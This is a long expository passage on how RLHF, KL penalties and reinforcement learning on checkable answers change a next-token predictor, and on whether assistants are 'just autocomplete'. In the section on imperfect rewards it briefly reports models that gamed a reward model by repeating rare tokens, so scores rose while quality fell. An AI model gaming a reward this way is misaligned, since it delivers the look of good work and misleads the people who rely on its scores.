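At β = 1, the quiz question's weight stays at 0.70, because e⁰ is 1. The biography's weight falls to 0.25 × e⁻¹, or 0.09, and the right answer's rises to 0.05 × e³, or 1.00. Dividing each weight by the total, 1.80, gives the probabilities in the table. Halving β doubles the exponents, so the right answer's factor grows from about 20 to about 403.

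Because of the penalty, the ideal model at β = 1 still writes another quiz question 39 percent of the time, although the right answer scores much higher. A model that always gave the right answer would get a reward of 3, but its divergence from the starting model would be ln 20, also about 3, so its J would be almost zero. Leaving the model unchanged would give a J of −0.10. The mixture in the table gives 0.59, the highest possible J.

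### What happens to a single token

An assistant trained this way still generates text one token at a time from a probability distribution, as the output claim says. What changes is what determines the probabilities. Adding up the ideal probabilities of all the answers that share an opening gives a rule for the next token:

new probability = old probability × V(text with the token) / V(text so far)

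V is the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the starting model might finish the answer from that point. A token becomes more probable if the answers it leads to are likely to score well.

Suppose that both the right answer and the invented biography begin with "The", and the quiz question begins with "Who". The base model gives "The" a probability of 0.30, and after "The" it continues with the invented biography five times out of six. The ideal model at β = 1 gives "The" a probability of 0.61, and after "The" it continues with the right answer 92 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for the base model. The probability of "The" roughly doubles, although the word is neither true nor helpful in itself, because the reward depends on the whole answer and the right answer has a high reward.

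This rule describes the probabilities that ideal training would produce. It does not imply that the network works through possible endings before it chooses a word.

### Forecasts and policies

The base model's 0.70 is a forecast that can be checked against existing text. If questions like this one lead to another quiz question 70 percent of the time in the training text, then 0.70 is correct and 0.39 is not. The loss measures the error. Averaged over whole answers in such text, it would be 0.75 for the base model and 1.43 for the ideal model at β = 1. Preference training therefore improved the model's answers but made it much worse at predicting that text. More pretraining on the same text would push the probabilities back toward the base model's.

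The 0.56 probability of the right answer is part of a policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here, an action is writing a particular answer. A policy can be bad, for example if it leads to answers that mislead people. But the 0.56 does not estimate how often anything occurs in existing text, so no document can prove it wrong.

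Rafailov and colleagues give an example in which predicting human writing differs from giving the answers people want. Suppose half of all people believe some misconception. A model has to account for that to predict human writing well, but nobody wants an assistant to assert the misconception in half of its answers on the subject. Similarly, a coding assistant needs to recognize common programming mistakes in order to fix them, but its users want code as good as the best in its training data, which may be rare.

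The tuned model still forecasts its own output in the sense that it will give the right answer 56 percent of the time if a program samples from it directly, but a loaded die "forecasts" its rolls in the same way. It is more plausible to say that the model forecasts what a good assistant would write. This fits instruction tuning, where the contractors' answers existed before training and the loss compared the model with them. The reinforcement learning stage has no such answers. The model learns from its own writing and the scores it receives, and those scores can directly make a particular answer less likely. The next-token loss only raises the probability of text that someone has supplied, and other text becomes less probable as a side effect.

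### The base model, reweighted

The best defense of the old description is consistent with all of this. It relies on the formula for π*, which multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor. On this view, an assistant is autocomplete weighted toward some completions over others.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) develops the idea formally. Bayesian updating starts with a prior probability for each possibility, multiplies it by how well that possibility fits some new evidence, and rescales the results. Here the starting model supplies the prior, and the reward supplies the evidence, which is a hypothetical observation that the text is of the desired kind. The ideal model therefore gives each text the probability that the starting model would give it if the text were already known to be good. *Conditioning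 Predictive Models* (2023) takes up the same result and treats RLHF as a way of putting conditions on a pretrained predictor.

A simple filter can produce the same distribution. A program could draw complete answers from the base model in the example and keep every right answer, about 5 percent of the quiz questions and about 2 percent of the biographies. Its output would match the β = 1 column exactly, though it would need about 11 draws for each answer it kept. Few people would say that a phone keyboard had stopped being predictive text because someone added a filter for swear words.

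Under this formula, two answers with the same score keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the starting model. If people like two phrasings equally, the assistant's choice between them would therefore still depend on which was more common in the text used to train the starting model.

Korbak and colleagues also argue from experiments that RLHF succeeds because it matches a target distribution, rather than because it maximizes reward. In translation, summarization, dialogue and other tasks, models trained to maximize reward without the KL penalty have lost fluency and variety and concentrated on a few high-scoring texts. This would be a problem even with a perfect reward, since nobody wants a model that can write only the single best text. A method that fits a model to a reweighted base distribution without reinforcement learning gets comparable results.

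This is a good reason to think that the text predictor matters a great deal to the finished assistant, but it doesn't make the assistant's probabilities predictions of text. Ordinary Bayesian updating uses an observation to improve a forecast of the world. RLHF uses no observation about a body of text, and it makes the model worse at forecasting the text that the base model learned from. The model doesn't become better at forecasting any other collection of documents either, unless one counts an imaginary collection that contains exactly what the reward favors.

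Calling a model "the base model reweighted" also rules out very little. Any model π is the ideal solution for some reward, because the reward for each answer can be defined as β ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), where π₀ is the base model. Rafailov and colleagues use this relation to train assistants directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. But it also holds for a model that responds to every question with chess moves, since a base model gives every token sequence some tiny probability. How much of the predictor remains depends on how large the reweighting factors are, which has to be measured.

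Real training does not reach the ideal solution either. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the network may be unable to represent π* with any setting of its weights. The algorithm also learns only from answers that the model happens to write. An answer with a probability of 0.05 turns up about once in 20 attempts, but one with a probability of one in a billion will probably never turn up, however high its reward. The penalty may also matter less than the derivation suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit KL penalty gave no better true quality than stopping training at the same distance from the starting model, before the model had settled at π*.

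Training on an imperfect reward moves a model further from the original next-word predictor. The reward model only approximates what people want, and after enough training its scores keep rising while the quality of the answers falls. Lambert describes models that learned to repeat rare tokens because a quirk in the reward model gave such text high scores. The Bayesian reading can account for this, since updating on that reward would favor the same nonsense. The phrase "predicts the next word" cannot explain the behavior without also specifying the reward.

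### Answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers does not use human judgments of style or helpfulness. Lambert gives the example of prompting a model for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A program extracts the final answer from the reply and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise.

Two replies that share hardly any words can both earn the full reward. A reply that copies a textbook solution but gets the last digit wrong earns nothing, although it would score nearly perfectly on next-token loss. The grading program checks only the final answer, so the model can write pages of working that resemble nothing in a textbook. Training often repeats the same problems hundreds of times, and each time the model learns from its own new attempts.

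Many developers have also dropped the KL penalty for this kind of training. Lambert explains that programs that check answers are harder to exploit than reward models, and that without the penalty the model can explore more during long runs. With β set to zero, the derivation above fails because it divides by β, and the Bayesian reading no longer describes the training objective. Any model that gives only correct answers maximizes the reward, whether or not it resembles the base model.

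The base model still has a strong influence. Training starts from it and proceeds in small steps, and Lambert reports work by Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) showing that reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to the starting model. Developers often restrict training to problems the model already solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time, because if every attempt fails, there is no success to reinforce. A defender of the autocomplete description can fairly say that this training often strengthens abilities the predictor already had.

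Researchers disagree about whether training lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve. They test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@32 is the chance that at least one of 32 is. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@32, it has made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve. Several groups have reported this pattern, which is called sharpening.

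Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, argue that sharpening comes from the usual order of training. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning directly to copies saved along the way. The reward depended on the final answer, with a bonus for format. On a set of grade-school math problems, a copy pretrained on only 4 billion tokens improved from about 2 percent to about 18 percent on pass@1, and its pass@32 also rose. When they first trained a copy on worked solutions, reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32.

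These results come from a small model and one subject. Some runs on the earliest copies failed to improve, and the researchers report the successful ones. The method also worked less well on competition problems until the researchers added 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to the pretraining data. A higher pass@32 does not prove that the model gained a new ability, since the base model might have found the same solutions in a thousand attempts. Still, the study is good evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than sharpen. In either case, this stage trains the model to get answers right, without comparing its words with any existing text.

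### How much of the training is reinforcement learning

The leading companies do not fully disclose how they train their models, so there is no reliable current figure for the share of computing that goes to reinforcement learning. In June 2025, industry analysts at SemiAnalysis wrote in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that spending on it was still generally small compared with spending on pretraining.

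The share has probably grown since then. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and attributes 18 months of improvement to post-training alone. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), the coding company Cursor disclosed that it had used more computing on reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5 than on pretraining the base model. The article also claims that post-training now uses more computing than pretraining at the leading labs, but one coding model is weak evidence for that, and R1, which the article also cites, used more computing for pretraining.

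The amount of computing a training stage uses is a poor measure of how much it changes a model's behavior. OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples.

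### The blurred line between base models and assistants

Recent methods mix the two stages described so far, prediction of human text and later training with rewards, partly by training on text that models wrote. For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI used about a million instruction-tuning examples, most of them written by other models, such as GPT-4o. DeepSeek generated a large number of answers with a version of R1 that had already gone through reinforcement learning, and filtered out those that were not good enough. It then used the next-token loss to train on a set of about 800,000 examples, roughly three-quarters of them reasoning problems. "Trained to predict the next token" is literally true of that step, but the tokens came largely from a model that DeepSeek had trained with rewards.

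Pretraining data has changed too. Bansal and colleagues used a pretraining mix that includes FLAN, a collection of language tasks phrased as instructions, so their "base" model had been trained on requests followed by answers before post-training. Web pages collected since 2022 can also contain conversations with ChatGPT and other assistants. Questions are more often followed by answers in such text, so a base model that learns to predict it will be more likely to answer a question.

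Recent base models can imitate the chat assistants in their training text. This supports the autocomplete description in one respect, because it means a pure text predictor can behave somewhat like an assistant. It also makes comparisons between base models and assistants harder to interpret. If a recent base model already answers questions, comparing it with the finished assistant understates how far the assistant is from a predictor of ordinary human writing. GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 are better for that comparison because OpenAI trained them before there were chat assistants to imitate.

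Developers could also bring rewards into the first stage. Bansal and colleagues tried averaging two updates in a single training step, one from the next-token loss on worked solutions and one from reinforcement learning. This gave the best pass@32 among the methods they tried that used one worked solution per problem, and it did better than applying the two updates in sequence. If a developer trained a model this way from early in pretraining, there would be no point at which it changed from a text predictor into something else, because each step would adjust the weights both to match existing text and to earn a reward.

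## How much of the text predictor remains in an assistant

Most assistants still write one token at a time from a probability distribution. In a base model, the probabilities are forecasts of what people write. Post-training could turn them into something else without changing the token-by-token process. Researchers have tested whether it does by comparing assistants with the base models they came from.

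### Exceptions to one token at a time

A typical diffusion language model starts with a passage of blanks and fills in many positions on each of several passes, so the end of a sentence may appear before its beginning. Google DeepMind demonstrated an experimental version, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025, and Inception released a commercial one, Mercury, the same year. Developers train these models to restore missing tokens in existing text, which is close to training them to predict the next token, but the models do not produce their output one token after another.

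Other departures are smaller. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. The standard method accepts or rejects drafted tokens in a way that preserves the distribution the large model would produce by drawing each token in turn, so only the speed changes. A product can also have the model write several complete answers, each token by token, and use a separate procedure to choose the best or most common one to show the user.

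### Predicting other people's writing

The usual measure of how well a model predicts a text is perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss:

perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between, so lower is better. A model that always divided its probability evenly among 10 tokens, including the actual next token, would have a perplexity of 10. On OpenAI's held-out code, GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7, and the recent model's loss of 0.76 corresponds to 2.1.

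*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) measured the perplexity of base models and of assistants built from them. It compared Meta's Llama 2 with two tuned versions, Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2, and the Allen Institute's OLMo with its RLHF version. The nine test collections included Wikipedia, general web pages, scientific preprints, BBC stories published after the models were built, one set of instructions with responses, and three sets of conversations with assistants.

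Li and colleagues found that the tuned models had higher perplexity than their base models across the collections. This was expected for Wikipedia and web pages, since preference training gives a model no reason to keep predicting them. But the tuned models also predicted conversations worse, even those that resemble the data developers use for preference training. This result matters more because it tests the idea that a tuned model forecasts what a good assistant would write, in which case it should predict chat better than its base model does.

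The loss of predictive skill might be superficial. For example, chat models learn to expect special markers around each message, which ordinary documents lack. To test this, Li and colleagues trained every model further on each collection, using the next-token loss. The chat models still did worse than the base models that received the same training. More training might have closed the gap, and the researchers say only that recovering the old ability is not trivial.

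A test called the Shannon game can show whether tuning only distorted a model's probabilities or also worsened its ranking of the possible next words. The model guesses the next word in order of its own ranking, and its score is the number of wrong guesses before the right one. On passages from LAMBADA, a collection in which the last word depends on the whole passage, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model averaged 7.6 wrong guesses and its chat version averaged 10.0. The 70-billion-parameter base and chat models averaged 6.2 and 8.6. The larger chat model's first guess was right 66 percent of the time, against 68 percent for its base, so most of the damage was further down its ranking.

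These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and developers have since added far more reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because the companies do not release the base models.

### Confidence and calibration

The RLHF models were much better than the base models at predicting their own text. When Li and colleagues gave an RLHF model text it had written, the model assigned its most probable next token an average probability of nearly 0.9. For base models the figure was well below 0.7, whether the text was their own or a person's. On text by people, the RLHF models were slightly less certain than the base models. The gap in confidence remained when the researchers adjusted the sampling so that both kinds of model wrote equally varied text.

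This pattern suits a policy better than a forecast of human writing.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that post-training made GPT-4 less well calibrated. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a 70 percent chance of being right, about 70 percent of them are right. OpenAI gave GPT-4 multiple-choice exam questions and compared the probability it put on each answer with how often such answers were right. The average gap was 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 points afterwards.

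Next-token training and reinforcement learning reward different things. Suppose the answer to a certain kind of question is A 70 percent of the time, and the model can't tell which times. The next-token loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. A reward for correct answers is highest when the model always answers A, which means a probability of 1. Reinforcement learning therefore tends to push probabilities away from the true frequencies even when it improves the answers. GPT-4's remaining calibration was still useful, however. OpenAI's comparison also covers only the probabilities of answer tokens, not what the assistant writes when someone asks how sure it is.

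### Answers with the same skeleton

Li and colleagues then looked at how this confidence affects the tuned models' answers. They drew 100 answers to each of 80 prompts from base models and from RLHF models. To keep the variety of wording similar, they set top-p to 0.7 for the base models and 0.9 for the tuned ones. They aligned the 100 answers to each prompt with MAFFT, a program biologists use for DNA and protein sequences.

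The tuned models' answers shared anchor spans, the researchers' term for passages of at least 30 characters that occur at the same aligned position in at least a fifth of the answers. When an RLHF model was asked for the main differences between Python and JavaScript, most of its 100 answers contained the same several long anchor spans, word for word and in the same order, with more varied text between them. The researchers found no such structure in the base model's answers. On average, 60 percent of a tuned model's answers to a prompt shared a run of ten tokens, and a quarter shared a run of 25 tokens, about the length of a sentence.

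Li and colleagues interpret anchor spans as an implicit blueprint that keeps a long answer coherent by returning it to familiar text. To look for evidence of this, they used probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to predict the tokens one, two and three places beyond the next one from the activations in the 28th of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers. The probes were more accurate for the RLHF model's own text than for the base model's. But the RLHF model's text is easier to predict in any case, so this result does not by itself show that the network plans ahead. Answering that question requires studies that trace the network's internal computations.

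### How few tokens change

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Bill Yuchen Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared base models and assistants token by token and concluded that tuning changes very little. They gave 1,000 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat and recorded its replies. At each position in a reply, they gave the base model the request and the reply so far, and checked where it ranked the token that the chat model had chosen.

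The base model ranked the assistant's token first at 77.7 percent of positions and in its top three at 92.2 percent. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. Many of the remaining tokens concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "Remember". The two models mostly agreed on the words that carried the facts of an answer. The differences were largest at the start of a reply and shrank as it went on. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", a base model could often complete the answer fluently.

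The researchers then tried to get the same effect without any tuning, by putting instructions and three carefully styled example answers in front of each request to a base model. By their measures, strong base models prompted this way matched or beat Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat. That is good evidence that much of what made those two assistants useful was already in their base models. Both came out in 2023, before developers did much reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

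Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team has since repeated the token comparison for reinforcement learning, in *Sparse but Critical* (2026). The team compared Qwen2.5 32B with two versions of it trained on mathematics problems, SimpleRL and DAPO, and checked the pattern on other models, including the newer Qwen3 8B. The next-token distributions of the base model and SimpleRL were almost identical at more than 98 percent of positions. For DAPO, which was trained without a KL penalty for drifting from the base model, they were almost identical at more than 83 percent. Where the distributions differed, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80 percent of the time. Supervised training on example answers changed many more positions than reinforcement learning did.

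The Qwen team also tested how much these few tokens matter. One model answered problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and the other chose the token only at positions where the two models' distributions clearly differed.

| Trained version | Who writes, and who supplies the swapped tokens | Tokens swapped per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base model writes, trained model supplies | 38 (3.9%) | 8% | over 25% |
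| SimpleRL | Trained model writes, base model supplies | 29 (5%) | 26% | under 9% |
| DAPO | Base model writes, trained model supplies | 280 (7.8%) | 8% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Trained model writes, base model supplies | 173 (10.1%) | 45% | under 9% |

Substituting a few dozen tokens was enough to give the base model all of SimpleRL's improvement, or to remove that improvement. Most of the base model's substitutes looked reasonable to a human reader but led the solution astray. The experiment does not show that a base model could have found the right tokens unaided, because the program needed the trained model at every step to determine where to substitute tokens.

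### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If reinforcement learning mostly promotes tokens that the base model already ranked highly, the base model, given enough tries, might solve everything the trained model can. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It compared models from several families before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with images.

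The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes a model find known solutions more reliably but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

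Lucky guesses could explain some of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would have about a 23 percent chance of being right at least once in 256 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 such problems from a grade-school set, and for 24 of them at least one solution used sound reasoning. The same was true for 5 of 6 AIME problems. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

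Yue and colleagues' argument that every solution already lies in the base model's distribution is weaker. It rests partly on the base model giving low perplexity to the trained model's answers, which they tested with 16 answers to each of two problems. The claim also needs a limit on k, the number of attempts, since typing at random would eventually produce any proof. They accept this and reply that a thousand or so attempts is realistic.

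In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Sun, Cao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems it could not solve at all beforehand. They turned Manufactoria, a puzzle game about sorting robots, into a small programming language that no model could have seen in training. Qwen3 4B, an instruction-tuned model, solved none of the test problems in one family in 128 attempts each. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed too, because no attempt earned a reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and after about 100 steps switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1 percent for roughly 450 more steps, then rose abruptly, and the final model solved the whole family.

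This is the clearest counterexample to the view that reinforcement learning can only sharpen, but it required a specially designed reward and a narrow family of puzzles. Sun and colleagues write that an easier task or a weaker setup gives sharpening instead, and their models still failed when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach. *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier benchmark with the same lead author, showed the same weakness in mathematics. Reinforcement learning improved isolated skills, but accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero.

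Results from 2026 support both sides. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) repeated the pass@256 comparison on five models, two of them from the newer Qwen3 family. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average by 0.5 percentage points, which agrees with Yue and colleagues. The researchers then picked 20 problems at the edge of what a model could solve, trained it on a stronger model's solutions to them, and resumed reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models. The gain came from adding training on worked solutions with the next-token loss. Yue and colleagues had also found that training a model on a stronger model's reasoning widened the range of problems it could solve.

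In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model failed before reinforcement learning but solved afterward. The base model solved all 29 at least once in 64 tries, and about 24 percent of its individual tries were correct. In a separate run, much of the early improvement was only in formatting. The share of answers in the required wrapper rose from 9 to 53 percent, while accuracy measured regardless of the wrapper changed much less. When the researchers extended the training by 2,000 steps, that accuracy rose from 30 to 41 percent, so longer training did improve reasoning somewhat.

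Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, report that reinforcement learning expands the range of problems that tool-using models can solve. Some of their questions required two searches in a row, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Out of 100 such questions, the base model solved 77 at least once in 64 attempts, and the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 81. The trained model gained five questions and lost one, and chance alone would produce a split at least that favorable about 11 percent of the time. The evidence is firmer that reinforcement learning did better than imitation. A model trained on expert solutions to the same practice problems solved only 73 of the questions. The reinforcement learning model solved nine that the imitation model didn't, and the imitation model solved one that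 the reinforcement learning model didn't.

Several groups think that new abilities come from combining old ones. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can acquire new skills during reinforcement learning by composing skills they already have. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) argues the same from an artificial grammar, where the researchers knew exactly what the model had seen in pretraining. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, and finds generalization that pass@k does not reveal. If these groups are right, part of the dispute is over whether to call a new combination of familiar steps a new ability.

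The evidence favors Yue and colleagues for small open models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics. The exceptions involve partial credit, a teacher's solutions, tools or new combinations of skills. The leading companies can use all of these, and their training runs are far longer than any in these studies, so the results do not set a limit on what current assistants have learned since pretraining.

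### Few changed tokens, different answers

The researchers who found large changes and those who found small ones used different texts. Lin and colleagues and the Qwen team mostly took the tuned model's answers and checked whether the base model would have chosen the same tokens. Li and colleagues used perplexity to measure how well the tuned model predicted text written by people. A base model can predict an assistant's answers fairly well, because clear, polite answers are one of the many kinds of text it has learned to continue. The assistant predicts other writers less well, because tuning has lowered the probability it gives to most of those kinds of text. The probes showed the same asymmetry, with the base model's activations predicting the RLHF model's later tokens better than the RLHF model's activations predicted the base model's.

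The KL penalty in RLHF permits this because it is asymmetric. It penalizes a tuned model heavily for writing things that its base model would not, but only lightly for no longer writing things that the base model would. Suppose a base model splits its probability evenly between two answers, and the tuned model gives 0.9999 to one of them. The divergence used in the penalty is then 0.69, and it could barely rise further even if the second answer's probability fell to zero. The divergence in the other direction is 3.9, and it would grow without limit as that probability approached zero.

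Counting tokens also makes the change look smaller than it is. Grammar, spelling and the preceding words determine most tokens, and two competent models will predict the same ones whatever their purposes. After "I'm sorry, but I", a base model and an assistant will both continue with a refusal. The important choice came earlier, in whether to open with "I'm sorry" or "Here", but a count of changed tokens gives that choice the same weight as a changed comma.

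A tuned model and its base model can agree on 92 percent of tokens and still write very different replies, because the differences in probability at the other tokens multiply. Imagine a 200-token reply on which the two models agree except at 16 positions, about the share of tokens that Lin and colleagues found outside the base model's top three. If the tuned model gives its token a probability of 0.9 at each of those positions and the base model gives it 0.05, the tuned model is 18 times as likely to make each choice and about 10²⁰ times as likely to write that exact reply. This is not the ratio of good answers to bad ones, because many other wordings would serve the user equally well.

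Early choices can influence more of the text than later ones, although the Qwen team found important positions throughout solutions, and accuracy changed gradually as the team swapped more of them. In *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026), the decisive choice is which method to use. The researchers taught a small model two ways to solve arithmetic puzzles, working forward from the start or backward from the result. Each method suited a different type of puzzle, but the model picked between them at random and was about 80 percent accurate. Reinforcement learning on longer puzzles taught it to match the method to the puzzle, and its accuracy on those puzzles reached at least 95 percent. Models that had learned only one method leveled off at about 50 or 60 percent, and the researchers saw no new method emerge.

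Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, reduced the question to a single choice between answering at once and working step by step. Their models read 50 numbers, each 1 or −1, and had to give the product. A quarter of the training examples showed the running product at every step, and the rest gave only the result. A model trained on next-token prediction learned to reproduce this mixture. It worked step by step a quarter of the time and got those answers right, but guessed the rest of the time. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, it always gave the more common short answer, so it did no better than chance even after more than ten million examples. The model made the choice at the start of its answer, when it could either stop after one number or keep going.

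Reinforcement learning then needed only a few more examples to raise accuracy to 100 percent, because the model already had the method and only had to learn to use it every time. Always using it made the model a worse predictor of its training text, where three-quarters of the answers are short.

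## Why a training objective is not a present function

Tsilivis and colleagues trained a network on a single next-token loss, and it learned both to work step by step and to guess. Someone who knew only the loss therefore couldn't tell which the network was doing on a given problem. People who argue that chat assistants are "just autocomplete" usually assume that the training objective is enough to determine this.

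### The argument, step by step

People who call an assistant autocomplete rarely set out their reasoning in full. A fair reconstruction looks like this:

1. Developers trained the system to predict the next token.
2. A system's function is whatever its developers trained it to do.
3. So the system's function is to predict the next token.
4. A system that is working properly does nothing beyond its function.
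5. So predicting the next token is all that the system does.

The argument moves from the training claim to the process claim. Premise 1 is true of a base model but leaves out the reinforcement learning that an assistant then goes through. Premise 2 depends on what a function is, which philosophers have disputed for decades. Premise 4, that a working system does nothing beyond its function, is false of both base models and assistants on any account of function.

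What a system "does" can mean either the result it delivers or everything that goes on inside it. A paper on interpreting neural networks by He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) uses a supermarket cash register to illustrate the three levels at which the neuroscientist David Marr thought people should study any system that processes information. The computational level concerns what the system computes, which for the register is a sum. The algorithmic level concerns the steps it takes and how it represents the numbers, which could be in decimal, binary or even Roman numerals. The implementation level concerns the parts that carry out the steps, such as gears or silicon circuits. Knowing that a register adds does not reveal its algorithm or its parts.

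"Predicts the next token" describes the network at Marr's computational level. If "does" refers only to the result, premise 4 is true, but the conclusion is then only that the network outputs a distribution over next tokens, which nobody disputes. If "does" includes what happens inside, the conclusion is the process claim, but premise 4 is false, because a working register also carries digits from one column to the next. The argument seems to work only if the reader switches meanings partway through.

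The levels error can therefore occur twice, in moving from how a system came about to what it is for (premise 2) and from what it is for to how it works (premise 4).

### Proximate and ultimate causes

Biologists have long distinguished a trait's history from its mechanism. In 1961 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr gave four answers to the question of why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started its migration on the night of August 25. The bird eats insects and would starve if it stayed for the winter, and it had inherited a genetic makeup that leads it to migrate under certain conditions. Mayr called these ultimate causes, which explain why there are birds that respond to those conditions by migrating. The shortening days had also made the bird ready to leave, and a mass of cold air passed over that day. He called these proximate causes, because they acted on the bird's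 body at the time. All four answers are correct, and the fact that migrating saves the warbler from starvation is no reason to deny that it responded to the length of the day.

When GPT-2 continues "the sky is" with "blue", the ultimate cause is that "blue" often followed those words in the training text, so the training program adjusted the weights to make it more likely. The proximate cause is that the current weights give "blue" a high score after those words, and the sampling procedure picks it. When Claude names Rutherford B. Hayes as the president in 1880, the ultimate causes include pretraining on history books and later training to answer questions. The proximate causes are the question, the hidden instructions and the current weights.

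The training loss does not directly cause a model's output. Calculating the loss requires the true next token, which doesn't exist when a model writes something new. The weights also stay fixed during use, as Millière and Buckner point out, so nothing pushes the network toward better predictions while it answers.

In 1963, Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behavior, argued that a full explanation of a behavior answers four questions. These questions may also be useful to AI researchers.

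| Tinbergen's question | Birdsong | A base model's output | An assistant's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causation: what produces it now? | Hormones, nerve circuits, a rival nearby | The prompt, the weights and the sampling procedure | The same, plus hidden instructions and results from tools |
| Survival value: how does it help its owner last? | It attracts mates and keeps rivals away | It gives developers a good basis for an assistant | It helps users, who keep using the product |
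| Ontogeny: how did it develop in this individual? | The young bird heard songs and practiced | Pretraining | Pretraining and post-training |
| Evolution: how did it arise in the lineage? | Ancestral songs changed over generations | Developers reused designs and data from earlier models | The same, plus training methods that had worked on earlier assistants |

"Developers trained it to predict the next token" describes how a model developed (its ontogeny), fully for a base model and partly for an assistant. The process claim describes how the model produces its output now (causation).

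History and mechanism interact. Kevin Laland and other biologists argued in 2011 that organisms alter the selection pressures on them, so proximate causes feed back into ultimate ones. Reinforcement learning involves similar feedback, because the training program can reinforce only answers that the model writes. This interaction is a reason to study both history and mechanism, but it doesn't justify inferring one from the other.

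### Two accounts of function

Premise 2, that a system's function is whatever its developers trained it to do, resembles a respectable family of philosophical views, selected-effect accounts of function. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is an effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but only pumping is their function, because it explains why animals have hearts. In 1984 Ruth Millikan developed a version based on copying, in which a trait's function is what earlier copies of it did that led to further copies. A thing can have a function that it almost never performs. The function of sperm, for example, is to fertilize an egg, though hardly any do.

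Robert Cummins offered an alternative in 1975, the causal-role account, which defines a part's function as what it contributes to some ability of a larger system that we want to explain. The part's history doesn't matter, so a heart grown in a laboratory, with no ancestors, would have the function of pumping as soon as a surgeon connected it to a circulatory system. The function also depends on which ability we are explaining. The heart's thumping sound has a function if we are explaining how doctors diagnose heart disease.

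On a selected-effect account, a base model as a whole has the function of predicting the next token, because the training program kept the changes to its weights that lowered the loss. For an assistant, later training also kept changes that led to preferred or correct answers, so producing such answers is also part of its function. On the causal-role account, a network's function depends on the system it is part of. A base model in a program that continues text has the function of supplying probabilities for the next token. If a company puts the same network into software that sorts mail, its function there is sorting. When Claude repaired Kelsey Piper's video game, the network's function was to work out what had gone wrong and how to fix it.

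Suppose a file of random numbers happened to match GPT-2's weights exactly. This accidental network would turn every prompt into the same probabilities as GPT-2, by the same calculations. It would have no function on a selected-effect account, because nothing selected it, but on the causal-role account it would have the same functions as GPT-2. Since two networks with different histories can work identically, a description of a network's history cannot also be a description of how it works.

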